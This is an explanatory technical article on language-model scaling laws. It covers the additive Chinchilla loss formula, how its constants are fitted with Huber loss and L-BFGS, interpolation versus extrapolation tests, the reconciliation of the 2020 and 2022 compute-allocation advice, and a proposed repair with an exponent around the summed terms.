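# Choosing a Formula for Language Model Loss: Interpretable Parameters, Fit Quality and Extrapolation

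## What a loss-prediction formula is and how it is tested

A language model learns to predict the next piece of a text. Its loss is a number that measures how good those predictions are, and lower is better. Bigger models trained on more text reach a lower loss, and the improvement is regular enough that researchers can fit a short formula, called a scaling law, to many cheap training runs and use it to predict the loss of an expensive one. Several scaling laws are in use. They differ little over the runs that researchers fit them to, but sometimes a good deal over the runs that developers want to predict, so it is hard to tell from the cheap runs alone which formula to trust.

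### Loss, size, data and compute

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The loss is the average of $-\ln p$ over many positions, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The logarithm is natural, so the unit is the nat. A loss of 2 nats per token corresponds to a typical probability of $e^{-2}$, about 0.135, for the right token. Perplexity is $e$ raised to the loss (about 7.4 in this case), so the two measures rank models identically. A model that has learned nothing spreads its probability evenly over a vocabulary of $V$ tokens and has a loss of $\ln V$. *Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant and Liu, 2026) gives this baseline as 10.37 nats for a vocabulary of 32,000.

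The relevant loss is measured on text the model did not see in training, and is called the held-out loss. If no text repeats during training, each batch is new to the model when it arrives, so the running training loss can stand in for the held-out loss. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the field's most common formula, used the training loss this way.

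Three quantities describe the scale of a run. $N$ is the number of model parameters, the weights that training adjusts. $D$ is the number of training tokens. $C$ is the training compute in floating-point operations, and $C \approx 6ND$ because each token uses roughly six operations per parameter, two to make the prediction and four to calculate how to correct it. Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann and colleagues trained to test their conclusions, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which took about $5.9 \times 10^{23}$ operations. A scaling formula also has parameters, a few constants that researchers estimate from the runs. These are called "fitted parameters" and are not counted in $N$.

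### What the formulas are for

Developers use the formulas to divide a compute budget between model size and training text. With $C$ fixed, a bigger model must be trained on less text, so they look for the pair $(N, D)$ with $6ND = C$ that gives the lowest predicted loss. An influential 2020 paper by Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most of a tenfold increase in compute into size, with a model 5.5 times bigger and only 1.8 times more tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that both should grow by the same factor, about 3.2. The model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and about 300 billion training tokens. Chinchilla, a quarter of the size but trained with the same compute, beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks.

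The other use is forecasting. A developer can usually afford only one training run at the largest scale and wants to predict its loss beforehand. According to *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026), the leading laboratories rely almost exclusively on a one-dimensional version of the formula for this. They scale up parameters and tokens together at a fixed ratio and fit the loss as a function of compute alone.

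Loss forecasts have recently gained a political use as well. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers adopt common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss curve and praised loss as a research tool, but argued that as a limit it misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, the later training stage that it does not measure. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, immediately pointed out that the two companies' figures are not directly comparable,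 because Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word, which lowers their loss per token.

### Why the curve bends

A power law has the form $y = A x^{-a}$. Taking logarithms gives $\ln y = \ln A - a \ln x$, so the power law is a straight line with slope $-a$ on a plot with logarithmic scales on both axes. Every tenfold increase in $x$ multiplies $y$ by the same factor.

Loss cannot follow such a line forever, because text is partly unpredictable. Even an ideal predictor could not know which of several reasonable words a writer will choose. The usual remedy is to add a constant:

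$$L(C) = E + A\,C^{-a}$$

Here $E$ is the irreducible loss, the value that the formula approaches as compute grows without limit, and the rest is the reducible loss. Only the reducible part is a power law. The slope of the total on the log-log plot is

$$\frac{d \ln L}{d \ln C} = -a\,\frac{L - E}{L},$$

which shrinks towards zero as $L$ comes down to $E$. The line flattens into a curve.

To see how much this matters, suppose that $E$ is 1.8 and that the reducible loss halves with every tenfold increase in compute. The last column gives the forecast from a straight line drawn through only the first two runs.

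| Compute (relative) | Reducible loss | Total loss | Straight-line forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| 100 | 0.4 | 2.2 | 1.99 |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 1.52 |

By the fourth row the straight line has gone below the floor of 1.8. If the forecaster knew $E$, they could subtract it from every loss and the points would fall on a straight line again. But no run reaches $E$, so researchers have to estimate it from the slight bend in the small runs, where the reducible part is still large and the bend is hardest to see. They have to estimate $A$ and $a$ from the same points at the same time.

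With two inputs the most common formula is the additive or Chinchilla form,

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}},$$

which Hoffmann and colleagues based on a standard decomposition of prediction error. It contains a second source of bending. If $D$ stays fixed while $N$ grows, the loss levels off at $E + B/D^{\beta}$, and a shortage of data looks exactly like irreducible loss. Someone who varied only the size of the model could not tell them apart. This is why a fit in $N$ and $D$ needs runs that vary both.

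### Fitting the formula

Researchers begin by training a grid of models that vary in size and amount of training data. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with under 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to over 400 billion tokens. Later authors often reuse a public grid named Farseer. Videau and colleagues describe it as 404 combinations of 25 model sizes and 55 data budgets, with compute from $1.6 \times 10^{18}$ to $4.1 \times 10^{21}$ operations.

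The runs have to be comparable. Training normally lowers the learning rate (how far each update moves the weights) on a schedule that ends with the run, and a model halfway through a long schedule has a higher loss than a model whose schedule ended at that point. Hoffmann and colleagues attribute part of their disagreement with the 2020 paper to this effect. That paper used one schedule for all its models, so the losses it took from partway through training made short runs look worse than they are. More generally, Bryant and Liu treat every fit as conditional on one architecture, one data distribution and one training recipe, since a change in any of these changes the constants. Trends across a company's successive models are a different kind of evidence, because models released years apart can differ in recipe as well as scale. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*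 (2026), Cotra and Denain, with a colleague at the evaluation group METR, found that OpenAI's log-perplexity on a fixed set of held-out code has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. That acceleration neither confirms nor refutes a formula fitted to a single recipe.

Next comes a way to score a candidate set of constants. For each run $i$ the fitter takes the log residual, $r_i = \ln \hat{L}_i - \ln L_i$, where $\hat{L}_i$ is the predicted loss and $L_i$ the observed one. For small errors this is nearly the relative error, so $r_i = 0.01$ means a prediction about 1% too high. The standard procedure then adds up the Huber losses of the residuals (a penalty on the formula's errors, and no relation to the language model's loss):

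$$\text{Huber}_\delta(r) = \begin{cases} \tfrac{1}{2} r^2 & \text{if } |r| \le \delta \\ \delta\left(|r| - \tfrac{1}{2}\delta\right) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad \delta = 10^{-3}$$

The Huber loss penalizes small errors by their square, as in ordinary least squares, and large errors only in proportion to their size. If a formula misses one run by 1% and another by 10%, squared error penalizes the second miss a hundred times as much as the first, which can pull the whole curve towards that run. The Huber loss penalizes it about ten and a half times as much.

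The threshold $\delta$ is very small. Videau and colleagues report that the additive form misses runs inside the grid by about 0.8% on average, eight times $\delta$, so most runs probably fall in the linear part of the Huber loss, and the objective behaves much like a sum of absolute errors. *Theoretical Foundations of Scaling Law in Familial Models* (2025) reports that a larger $\delta$ tends to overfit the low-compute runs and predict held-out high-compute runs poorly, while a smaller one changes little. The choice also affects which runs influence the fit most. In the data of Hoffmann and colleagues, the low-compute runs had larger residuals, so the Huber loss discounted them as outliers and the fitted curve followed the high-compute runs more closely. That may be desirable in a forecast, but it is a side effect of the penalty rather than a deliberate weighting. The survey *How to Upscale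 Neural Networks with Scaling Law?* (2025) lists other studies that minimise squared error or absolute error.

What remains is to find the constants with the lowest total penalty. The additive form has five, and the penalty as a function of them is non-convex, which means that a search that only ever moves downhill can stop in a valley that is not the deepest one. The usual search method is L-BFGS, which walks downhill from a starting guess using the local slope and a running estimate of the curvature. It works with $e = \ln E$, $a = \ln A$ and $b = \ln B$, so that the predicted log loss is

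$$\ln \hat{L} = \ln\left(\exp(e) + \exp(a - \alpha \ln N) + \exp(b - \beta \ln D)\right).$$

This keeps $E$, $A$ and $B$ positive and lets the computer handle constants of very different sizes. Because the search can stop at a poor local minimum, researchers run it from many starting points and keep the best fit. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) gives the original starting grid: five values of $e$ from −1 to 1, six values each of $a$ and $b$ from 0 to 25, and five values each of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ from 0 to 2. The grid has 4,500 starting points.

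Even so, the procedure doesn't guarantee that the best result is the true minimum. Mlodozeniec and Frei built a slower search that does, and used it to check the usual method, run from a similar grid of 3,125 starting points. On four published datasets, the usual method ended with a penalty between 2% and 180% above the minimum. (Separately, fits with nearly the same penalty can have quite different constants.) Longer formulas make the search harder because each added constant multiplies the number of starting points. *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures* (2025) has formulas that add two or four constants for each source of training data. It therefore uses basin-hopping, which repeatedly jumps from one valley and descends again, and reaches a good fit with far fewer L-BFGS runs.

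Two papers that use the same formula can differ in all these decisions. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), another survey, offers a checklist for reporting them. It covers the checkpoints, penalty, optimiser and starting points used in the fit, and how the authors judged whether the result was correct.

### Interpolation and extrapolation

A close match to the fitted runs is weak evidence for a formula, since a curve with enough constants can fit almost any data. The natural check is to leave some runs out of the fit and predict their loss. The choice of runs to leave out determines what the check measures.

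If the researcher picks them at random, each one has neighbours in the fitted set that are a little bigger and a little smaller. The formula then only has to fill gaps, which is interpolation. If the researcher leaves out the most expensive runs, the formula has to reach beyond everything it has been fitted to, which is extrapolation, and that is the situation of a developer planning a new model. Videau and colleagues ran both kinds of test on two grids, Farseer and a smaller one of their own, SK-Grid. For the additive formula the average percentage errors were:

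| Held-out runs | Farseer | SK-Grid |
|---|---|---|
| Random, inside the grid | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Larger models | 1.48 | 0.83 |
| More data | 1.98 | 1.44 |
| Larger models and more data | 2.46 | 5.17 |

A reader who saw only the first row would expect errors under 1% everywhere. However, the 5.17 is based on only three runs, each of which used about $10^{22}$ operations, at least ten times as many as any run in the fitting set.

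Li and Maddison (2026), in *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, made the same point with the data behind Chinchilla. When they fitted the additive formula to a whole group of the original runs, it described them well, including those with the largest compute budgets. They then fitted it to only the low-compute runs and predicted the high-compute ones. The compute gap was 50, meaning that the largest held-out run used 50 times the compute of the largest fitted run. The predictions were worse, and they worsened further as the gap widened.

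The compute gap is worth checking in any reported test, because the share of runs held out does not determine it. Bryant and Liu, for example, hold out roughly the 10% of runs that used the most compute and, in a separate test, the runs with the most data. On a densely filled grid, the top tenth by compute may begin just above the fitted range, while on a sparse one it may lie far beyond. Two papers can therefore both claim good extrapolation after tests of very different difficulty. *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?* found that most of the work it surveyed did not validate its fits.

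### Measuring the error

Papers on scaling laws report prediction error in three main ways. For $M$ held-out runs with log residuals $r_i$ as above, they are the mean absolute percentage error, the root mean squared log error, and the average Huber loss:

$$\text{MAPE} = \frac{100}{M}\sum_i \frac{|\hat{L}_i - L_i|}{L_i} \qquad \text{RMSE}_{\log} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{M}\sum_i r_i^2} \qquad \overline{H} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_i \text{Huber}_\delta(r_i)$$

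MAPE is the easiest to read. RMSE$_{\log}$ is on nearly the same scale once multiplied by 100, so 0.02 means errors of around 2%, but a single large error raises it more. For four predictions with log residuals of 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.05, the MAPE is about 2% and the RMSE$_{\log}$ is 0.026. The average Huber loss is about 0.00002, which is useful mainly for comparing formulas on the same runs. All three metrics depend only on the ratio of predicted to observed loss, so they are the same whether the loss is in nats or bits.

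The coefficient of determination, $R^2$, is a poor measure of how well a formula extrapolates to a few large runs. It depends on the squared error divided by the variance of the observed losses, and the losses of these runs are so close together that the variance is tiny. Videau and colleagues found $R^2$ unstable on such sets, often small or strongly negative, and report it only for interpolation.

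A small percentage error in the loss can also be a large error in the part that training can still reduce. In the last row of the invented example, the loss is 2.0 and the reducible part is 0.2, so a 1% error in the loss is a 10% error in the reducible part. At that point on the curve, lowering the loss by 1% takes about 1.4 times the compute. A difference of half a percentage point between formulas can therefore decide how a developer spends a large budget.

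### Three senses of "interpretable"

Researchers who prefer one formula to another often call it interpretable, and they mean at least three things by the word.

In the mildest sense, a formula is interpretable if each term has a clear meaning. In the additive form, Hoffmann and colleagues read $E$ as the loss of an ideal predictor, $A/N^{\alpha}$ as the extra loss from limited model size, and $B/D^{\beta}$ as the extra loss from limited training on a limited sample. Bryant and Liu call the three terms in their longer formula undercapacity, undertraining and overfitting. Anyone can check such readings on paper by letting $N$ or $D$ go to infinity and seeing which term vanishes. This check uses no data, so it doesn't show that the fitted numbers are right.

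A stronger claim is that the fitted values are identifiable, meaning that the runs determine them and that another sample of runs or another optimiser would give much the same values. Researchers test this by refitting the formula. Bryant and Liu, for instance, draw 200 random resamples of the fitting runs and fit the formula to each from scratch. This gives a range for each prediction, and the same method gives a range for each constant.

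The most ambitious claim is that a parameter corresponds to something measurable in the training process or the data without fitting any loss curve. Hoffmann and colleagues make such a claim when they write that $E$ should correspond to the entropy of natural text, its built-in unpredictability. Li and Maddison go further by deriving their formula from a simplified model of training in which some constants describe the curvature of the loss surface. They point to experiments in which that curvature follows a power law in real language models, as their derivation assumes. In *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy*, Liu relates one part of the loss to the width of the network. In this account, a model has to represent many more features than it has dimensions, so the features interfere, and the resulting loss falls in inverse proportion to the width.

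A parameter can have one of these properties without the others. An exponent with a clear role can still change widely from one refit to the next, and a value can be stable across refits without matching anything that anyone has measured. How much this matters depends on the use. A forecast can be accurate even with wrong constants, as long as their errors cancel over the range in question. Wrong constants matter more when dividing a compute budget, because the best split between $N$ and $D$ depends on the individual values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$, so an error in either one changes the size of the model that the developer builds.

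## The additive Chinchilla formula and the case for keeping it

The additive formula replaced an older one, which Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, fitted to models of up to 1.5 billion parameters:

$$L(N, D) = \left[\left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{\alpha_N/\alpha_D} + \frac{D_c}{D}\right]^{\alpha_D}$$

It has four fitted parameters. The loss reduces to a pure power law in each limit, $(N_c/N)^{\alpha_N}$ with unlimited data and $(D_c/D)^{\alpha_D}$ with unlimited model size. The fit gave $\alpha_N = 0.076$ and $\alpha_D = 0.103$, so doubling the size of a model with plenty of data lowers its loss by about 5%.

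Kaplan and colleagues chose this shape to meet three requirements. Changing the vocabulary rescales the loss, so it should alter only the constants $N_c$ and $D_c$. If either model size or data is unlimited, the loss should follow a power law in the other. Finally, the extra loss from limited data should shrink like $1/D$ when $D$ is large, as sampling noise does. They admitted that this last requirement had much weaker theoretical support, although it is why $N$ and $D$ enter the formula differently. They thought the best argument for the formula was that it fitted the data.

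Hoffmann and colleagues removed the outer exponent and added a constant, which gives the additive form, $L = E + A/N^{\alpha} + B/D^{\beta}$. Size and data now contribute separately to the loss, which levels off at $E$ instead of falling to zero. Kaplan and colleagues knew that the loss had to level off somewhere but saw no sign of this in their runs.

The symbols changed meaning too. In 2020, $N$ excluded the embedding parameters, which form the table that turns each token into a list of numbers. $D$ was the size of a dataset that the model could train on many times, until its held-out loss stopped improving. In 2022, $N$ included all parameters, and $D$ was the number of tokens processed in less than one pass through the data. Kaplan and colleagues derived the 2020 allocation advice from a separate formula in model size and training steps, not from the formula above. That separate formula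 was already a sum of two power laws.

### What the three terms stand for

Hoffmann and colleagues justify their formula by comparing three predictors. Call the ideal predictor of the next token $f^*$, the best possible transformer with $N$ parameters $f_N$, and the model that training actually produces $\bar{f}_{N,D}$. Then

$$L(\bar{f}_{N,D}) = L(f^*) + \left[L(f_N) - L(f^*)\right] + \left[L(\bar{f}_{N,D}) - L(f_N)\right].$$

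This is true by construction, since the intermediate losses cancel. The three parts are the entropy of text, the loss added by limited capacity and the loss added by limited training. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) compares capacity to the aperture of a telescope and training to the exposure time. A wider aperture and a longer exposure both reveal finer detail, and each can partly make up for a lack of the other.

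Hoffmann and colleagues first make assumptions when they replace the brackets with $A/N^{\alpha}$ and $B/D^{\beta}$. Theory gave them a rough idea of the exponents. For two-layer networks, the capacity term should fall as $1/N^{1/2}$, and the training term can fall no faster than $1/D^{1/2}$. The fit gave $\alpha = 0.34$ and $\beta = 0.28$, so the theory supports the general shape but not the fitted values.

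It is harder to justify leaving $N$ out of the training term, since the bracket it replaces depends on $N$. The Chinchilla paper argues that the convergence rate of stochastic optimisation should depend only on how smooth the loss is, not on the number of dimensions. This argument is incomplete because smoothness may itself change with model size, and even if the exponent is the same for all models, the term's coefficient need not be.

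### Dividing a compute budget

Suppose a developer has a budget $C = 6ND$. Substituting $D = C/(6N)$ leaves the loss as a function of size alone:

$$L(N) = E + A N^{-\alpha} + B\left(\frac{6N}{C}\right)^{\beta}$$

A larger $N$ shrinks the capacity term and, by using up tokens, raises the training term. Setting the derivative to zero and multiplying by $N$ gives

$$\alpha \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} = \beta \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

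At the optimum, then, the two kinds of excess loss stand in the fixed ratio $\beta : \alpha$. They are equal if the exponents are equal. Solving for $N$ and $D$ gives

$$N^* = G\left(\frac{C}{6}\right)^{\frac{\beta}{\alpha+\beta}} \qquad D^* = \frac{1}{G}\left(\frac{C}{6}\right)^{\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}} \qquad G = \left(\frac{\alpha A}{\beta B}\right)^{\frac{1}{\alpha+\beta}}$$

The data exponent $\beta$ is in the numerator in the formula for size because a large $\beta$ means the loss from limited data falls quickly as tokens are added. A modest increase in tokens then keeps the terms in balance, and most of the new compute can go into size. The best number of tokens per parameter scales as $C^{(\alpha-\beta)/(\alpha+\beta)}$, so it stays constant only if $\alpha = \beta$.

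Take Gopher's budget, $5.76 \times 10^{23}$ operations. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, give the original constants with less rounding: $A = 406.4$, $B = 410.7$, $\alpha = 0.3392$, $\beta = 0.2849$ and $E = 1.693$. Then $G$ is about 1.30 and the exponents are 0.46 for size and 0.54 for data. The best model has about 40 billion parameters and 2.4 trillion tokens, or 59 tokens per parameter. The same constants also give predicted losses for the two models that really exist, whose budgets were roughly the same:

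| | Parameters | Tokens | Capacity term | Training term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimum of the formula | 40 billion | 2.4 trillion | 0.103 | 0.122 | 1.918 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.085 | 0.142 | 1.920 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 0.3 trillion | 0.053 | 0.221 | 1.967 |

Chinchilla is 75% larger than the optimum, yet its predicted loss is only about 0.002 higher. The loss curve is very flat near its minimum, so a moderate mistake in model size barely raises the loss, but the optimum is hard to locate. Rounding the exponents to 0.34 and 0.28 moves the optimum from 40 billion parameters to 32 billion. The constants from a later refit, *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), move it to about 72 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion tokens.

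Besides fitting the formula, Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best model size in two other ways. They traced the lowest loss that any run reached at each level of compute, and they fitted a parabola to the losses of different-sized models at each of nine compute budgets. These methods gave size exponents of 0.50 and 0.49, against 0.46 from the formula. The three methods put the best model for Gopher's budget between 40 and 70 billion parameters, and the team built Chinchilla at the top of that range, partly to limit the amount of data it needed. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher, which is strong evidence for smaller models and more data, but this doesn't confirm the formula's own optimum because nobody trained a model there.

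### Why the 2020 and 2022 advice differed

According to Kaplan and colleagues (2020), the best model size grows as $C^{0.73}$. Hoffmann and colleagues tested this recommendation against their own at $10^{21}$ operations. They trained a model of 4.74 billion parameters, close to the size Kaplan and colleagues recommended, and one of 2.80 billion, close to the size they recommended themselves. The smaller model finished with the lower loss.

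Most of the disagreement came from measurement rather than from the older formula. Pearce and Song showed this without training any large models. Embedding parameters grow in proportion to a network's width, while the rest grow roughly as its cube, so embeddings make up much of a small model and almost none of a large one. Leaving them out makes small models look smaller than they are, so the best size seems to rise faster with compute. Pearce and Song generated artificial training curves from the additive formula, covering the same range of sizes as the 2020 paper and leaving out the embeddings. The size exponent came out at 0.74 or 0.78, depending on which published constants they used. They then trained five models with fewer than 5 million parameters each and got 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

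The missing constant $E$ also explains much of the gap between two estimates of how fast loss falls with compute. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues found that the best achievable loss falls as $C^{-0.057}$. Under the additive formula, the reducible loss falls as $C^{-0.155}$ or $C^{-0.178}$, again depending on the constants. When Pearce and Song fitted a power law with no constant to their artificial small-scale data, they got exponents of 0.066 and 0.069, close to Kaplan's 0.057.

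In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) studied the discrepancy experimentally, with more than 900 training runs on two datasets. They started with a close imitation of the 2020 setup and corrected it step by step. Their starting point corresponds to the exponent of 0.88 that Kaplan and colleagues measured before a batch-size adjustment lowered it to 0.73.

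| Setup | Size exponent, OpenWebText2 | Size exponent, RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of the 2020 paper | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Last layer's compute included | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Shorter warm-up as well | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run as well | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Optimiser tuned for each model size, no decay | 0.52 | 0.50 |

Warm-up is the start of training, when the learning rate rises from zero. The 2020 paper used the same long warm-up for every model. Small models needed extra tokens to get through it, which made small budgets seem to need more data than they did. Hoffmann and colleagues had suspected the learning-rate decay instead. Matching the decay to each run lowered the loss but barely changed the allocation, and the result in the last row, obtained without any decay, agrees with their exponent.

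None of these corrections changes the formula. The scaling exponent fell from 0.84 to 0.50 on the same dataset because of how the experimenters counted parameters and tuned their runs. Comparing two published exponents therefore requires checking the counting and tuning first.

### The case for keeping the formula

The additive formula has five constants, and each can be tied to a visible feature of the data. By Bryant and Liu's count, some rivals have seven or nine, and a broken power law has three, plus three more for each break. Even five may be more than necessary. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) fixes both exponents at 1/3, which leaves three constants. The best ratio of tokens to parameters is then $(B/A)^3$ at every compute budget, and the reducible loss at the optimum falls as $C^{-1/6}$. The Chinchilla and Farseer runs agree well with that prediction.

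The closed-form answer also lets a developer see which constant drives a recommendation and work out how far an error in that constant would move it. Doing without a formula is not obviously safer. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) reports that the parabola method, for example, has systematic biases of its own. One possible source is that a parabola is always symmetric, while under the additive formula the loss at fixed compute is symmetric around its minimum in $\ln N$ only when $\alpha = \beta$.

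Nor does a more detailed formula necessarily give better advice. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) introduces a law with separate roles for training steps and batch size. At the best batch size it reduces to a Chinchilla-type formula, but its optimal model sizes agree with those from a direct additive fit only over a narrow range of compute. The paper's own conclusion is that the richer law is not the most reliable tool for dividing compute between $N$ and $D$. (This comparison treats the direct fit as the standard, so it cannot show that the direct fit is right.)

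A shared formula also makes studies comparable. Bryant and Liu call the additive form the canonical reference for compute-optimal training, and their own longer formula contains it as a limiting case. Outside language, *Scaling Laws, Tabular Data and Actuarial Ratemaking Models* (2026) applies the same sum and allocation argument to models that price insurance, with labelled rows of data in place of tokens. However, Pearce and Song point out that studies still differ over whether to count embeddings in $N$, and comparing values of $\alpha$ means little if the studies define $N$ differently.

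Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) give the most direct evidence that the advice holds despite mistakes, in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*. They found that a standard parameter count, applied to the published architectures of the 50 Chinchilla models, disagrees with every reported size, by 7.4% on average and by up to 15.2%. A modified count, which assumes five blocks of attention weights per layer instead of four, reproduces 44 of the reported sizes.

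Schaeffer and colleagues refitted the additive formula with each of the three sets of sizes and estimated the uncertainty from 4,000 bootstrap resamples. None of the five constants changed significantly, and the best ratio stayed near 20 tokens per parameter. For each tenfold increase in compute, the ratio fell by about 1.2 with the reported sizes but only 0.6 with the standard count, which is closer to the familiar rule of a constant ratio. These fits used the code from *Chinchilla Scaling*. As the worked example shows, the original constants give a ratio of 59 at Gopher's budget.

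They then corrupted the sizes on purpose, in four ways, and refitted each time:

| Error in model size | Range tested | Effect on the constants | Effect on the best tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply every size by $c$ | 0.001 to 1,000 | $A$ changes, $\alpha$ hardly moves | Shifts by a factor of about $1/c$, trend stays flat |
| Add $c$ to every size | 4 to 40 million, up or down | $\alpha$ ranges from 0.20 to 0.48, $E$ from 1.57 to 1.90 | Rises with compute if $c$ is positive, falls if negative |
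| Raise sizes to the power $s$, around their geometric mean | 0.32 to 3.2 | $\alpha$ is proportional to $1/s$ | Rises with compute if $s < 1$, falls if $s > 1$ |
| Random noise | Mild to extreme | Much wider uncertainty, $A$ and $\alpha$ almost undetermined at the extreme | Higher and far less certain |

Multiplying every size by the same factor is mostly harmless. If a developer overcounts every model by 15%, the recommended tokens per parameter drop by about 15%, and a developer who counts the new model in the same way ends up with nearly the same design. (The fit did break down for the two smallest multipliers, 0.001 and 0.004.)

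Adding or subtracting a constant is more serious, because it distorts small models more than large ones and so changes the exponent. If $\beta$ is 0.366, as in the refit, then an $\alpha$ of 0.20 makes the best ratio of tokens to parameters halve with every tenfold increase in compute, while an $\alpha$ of 0.48 makes it rise by more than a third. These values of $\alpha$ come from the most extreme shifts tested, the largest of which is nearly the size of the smallest model. But this kind of error is realistic, because leaving out embeddings has much the same effect as subtracting a constant. Embeddings account for about 16 million of the smallest model's 42 million parameters, and about 1% of the largest model's.

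Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the Chinchilla results hold up under sizeable perturbations. That is fair for proportional errors and moderate noise, but too generous for errors that vary with scale, like the one behind much of the 2020 advice. They also altered only the model sizes and fitted the additive formula every time. Their study therefore supports the claim that the Chinchilla advice is robust to bad inputs, provided the formula has the right shape.

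### What the plus sign assumes

In the additive formula, extra data lowers the loss by the same amount at every model size, so the mixed derivative $\partial^2 L / \partial N \partial D$ is zero. With the original constants, going from 300 billion to 1.4 trillion tokens lowers the loss by 0.078 nats, whether the model has 100 million parameters or 100 billion.

That is hard to believe of a very small model, which presumably runs out of capacity to learn from the extra text. Under the 2020 formula, smaller models gain less from extra data. With its own constants, the same increase in data lowers the loss by 0.053 nats at 100 billion parameters and by less than 0.001 at 100 million.

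The allocation result depends less on this assumption than the forecasts do. For a fixed compute budget, any increasing function of $A/N^{\alpha} + B/D^{\beta}$ has its minimum at the same $N$ and $D$ as the sum itself, so a formula can let size and data interact and still keep the closed-form answer. Videau and colleagues use this fact in their own formula, although refitting changes the constants and therefore the recommended ratio.

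How much the assumption matters also depends on which models developers want to predict, and few of those are now compute-optimal. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (2026) reports the training data of 257 released base models. The median dense model (one that uses all its parameters for every token) had 210 tokens per parameter between 10 and 100 billion parameters, 1,040 between 1 and 10 billion, and about 6,800 below 1 billion. Training this way makes sense because a smaller model is cheaper to run for as long as people use it. But it makes the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter less relevant, and the formula's forecasts for small models trained on very large amounts of data matter more. Those models lie towards the edges of the usual grids, where Videau and colleagues found the additive formula's largest errors.

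## Repairing the formula with a few extra terms

Videau and colleagues plotted the additive formula's errors on the Farseer grid by model size and amount of data, and found a saddle-shaped pattern. The predicted loss is too high in two opposite corners of the grid and too low in the other two, by up to several per cent, while the formula fits well in the middle. Noise would not produce such a pattern, so the formula probably lacks a term.

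That suggests a cautious repair: keep the interpretable terms and add only those needed to capture the pattern. Ideally, the longer formula reduces to the additive one at particular values of the new constants, so a fit can show whether the added terms make a difference.

### Do size and data interact?

Take a small model and a large one, $N_1$ and $N_2$, and train each on a little text, $D_1$, and on a lot, $D_2$. If the loss is a function of size plus a function of data, the extra text lowers it equally for both models. Three of the four losses then determine the fourth:

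$$L(N_2, D_2) = L(N_1, D_2) + L(N_2, D_1) - L(N_1, D_1)$$

If this fails by more than the noise, no choice of the two functions and the constant can make an additive formula correct. Every additive formula also has a mixed derivative $\partial^2 L/\partial N \partial D$ of zero, and checking for this is the same test on a tiny rectangle.

Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), who built the Farseer grid, had already run a coarser version of this test in *Predictable Scale*. They took the difference in loss between each run and one that used the same model and $\sqrt{2}$ times as many tokens. Under an additive formula that difference depends on $D$ alone, but in their runs it also depended on $N$.

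Videau and colleagues estimated the derivative itself. For each run, they fitted a polynomial in $\ln N$ and $\ln D$ to the nearest runs, giving closer ones more weight, and took the derivatives from its coefficients. They then converted from the logarithmic scale to ordinary units, which matters because the logarithm of a sum is not itself a sum.

The first derivatives looked nearly separable. The benefit of extra parameters grew with data only as $D^{0.13}$, and the benefit of extra tokens grew with model size only as $N^{0.07}$. Even these small exponents matter over a wide grid, since a hundredfold increase in data increases the benefit of an extra parameter by about 80%. The mixed derivative was non-zero across the grid and shrank roughly as $N^{-1.1} D^{-1.1}$. It was mostly negative, which means extra tokens mostly help a large model more than a small one.

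A non-zero estimate is weak evidence on its own, because a noisy estimate of zero is almost never exactly zero, and second derivatives amplify noise. The mostly constant sign and regular decay are much better evidence.

Adding a product term, $G/(N^{\mu} D^{\nu})$, is the obvious repair, but for a big enough model with little data the formula then predicts that more parameters raise the loss. The term's mixed derivative is $\mu\nu G N^{-\mu-1} D^{-\nu-1}$, so matching the negative sign requires a negative $G$. The term then rises towards zero as the model grows, which pushes the loss up. Videau and colleagues estimate $\mu$ at about 0.1, much smaller than the main size exponent, so this rise fades more slowly than the benefit of size.

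### One exponent around the sum

Their alternative, which they call the Skaling law, puts an exponent $k$ around the two terms:

$$L(N, D) = E + u^k, \qquad u = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

This is the Chinchilla formula when $k = 1$, and the formula Kaplan and colleagues used in 2020 when $\beta = 1$ and $E = 0$. Dan Busbridge and colleagues had already used the same expression in a 2025 paper on training small models to imitate large ones, and they noted in a footnote that it fitted better than either older formula.

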